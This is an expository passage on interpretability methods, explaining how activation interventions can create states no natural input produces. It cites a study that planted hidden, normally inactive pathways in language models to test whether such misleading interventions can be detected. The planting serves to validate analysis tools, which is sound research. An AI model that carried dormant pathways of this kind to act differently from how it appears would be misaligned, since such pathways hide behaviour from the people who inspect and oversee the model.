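Inserting an activation from one run into another can create a combination that no real input produces, just as shuffling a column can create an impossible house. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is almost unavoidable. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The states (1,0) and (0,1) are both on the edge of the circle, but combining the first value of (1,0) with the second value of (0,1) gives (1,1), which is outside it. Only boxes aligned with the axes avoid the problem, because every combination of values occurs in them.

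Grant and colleagues call such a state harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. In their example of a pernicious state, a small network recognises class A with either of two neurons. When they shift inputs from class B by the average difference between the classes, the network outputs A. But for one of these inputs, the output comes entirely from a third neuron, which is inactive for every natural input, so the intervention doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

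In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested how often this happens by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen made about 1.4 million interventions and, after each one, switched the pathways off to see whether the result had depended on them.

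Common measures of distance from natural states didn't identify the misleading successes. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", two such measures had AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46, so the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural states than the sound ones were. Liu and Chen did better by restricting later neurons to their usual ranges and measuring how much of the result disappeared. This test had AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside those ranges. It was much less reliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

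In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. This is reassuring, but the same test detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination of activations was unusual. The standard interventions used activations from matching prompts, or shifts between groups of prompts, so the result provides little evidence about zero ablation.

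Interventions found by optimisation are riskier. Liu and Chen searched for the direction in a model's activations that best changed its choice of pronoun. When a planted pathway pushed neurons outside their usual ranges, 81% to 100% of the successes relied mainly on that pathway. Optimal ablation also searches for a value that gives a desired output. Li and Janson acknowledge that it might activate unused mechanisms, but think that a network would seldom have many, because they would waste capacity. Liu and Chen did not test optimal ablation, and planted pathways can't show how common natural ones are. But their results suggest checking whether later neurons stay within their usual ranges before treating a good optimal-ablation score as evidence of how the network normally works.
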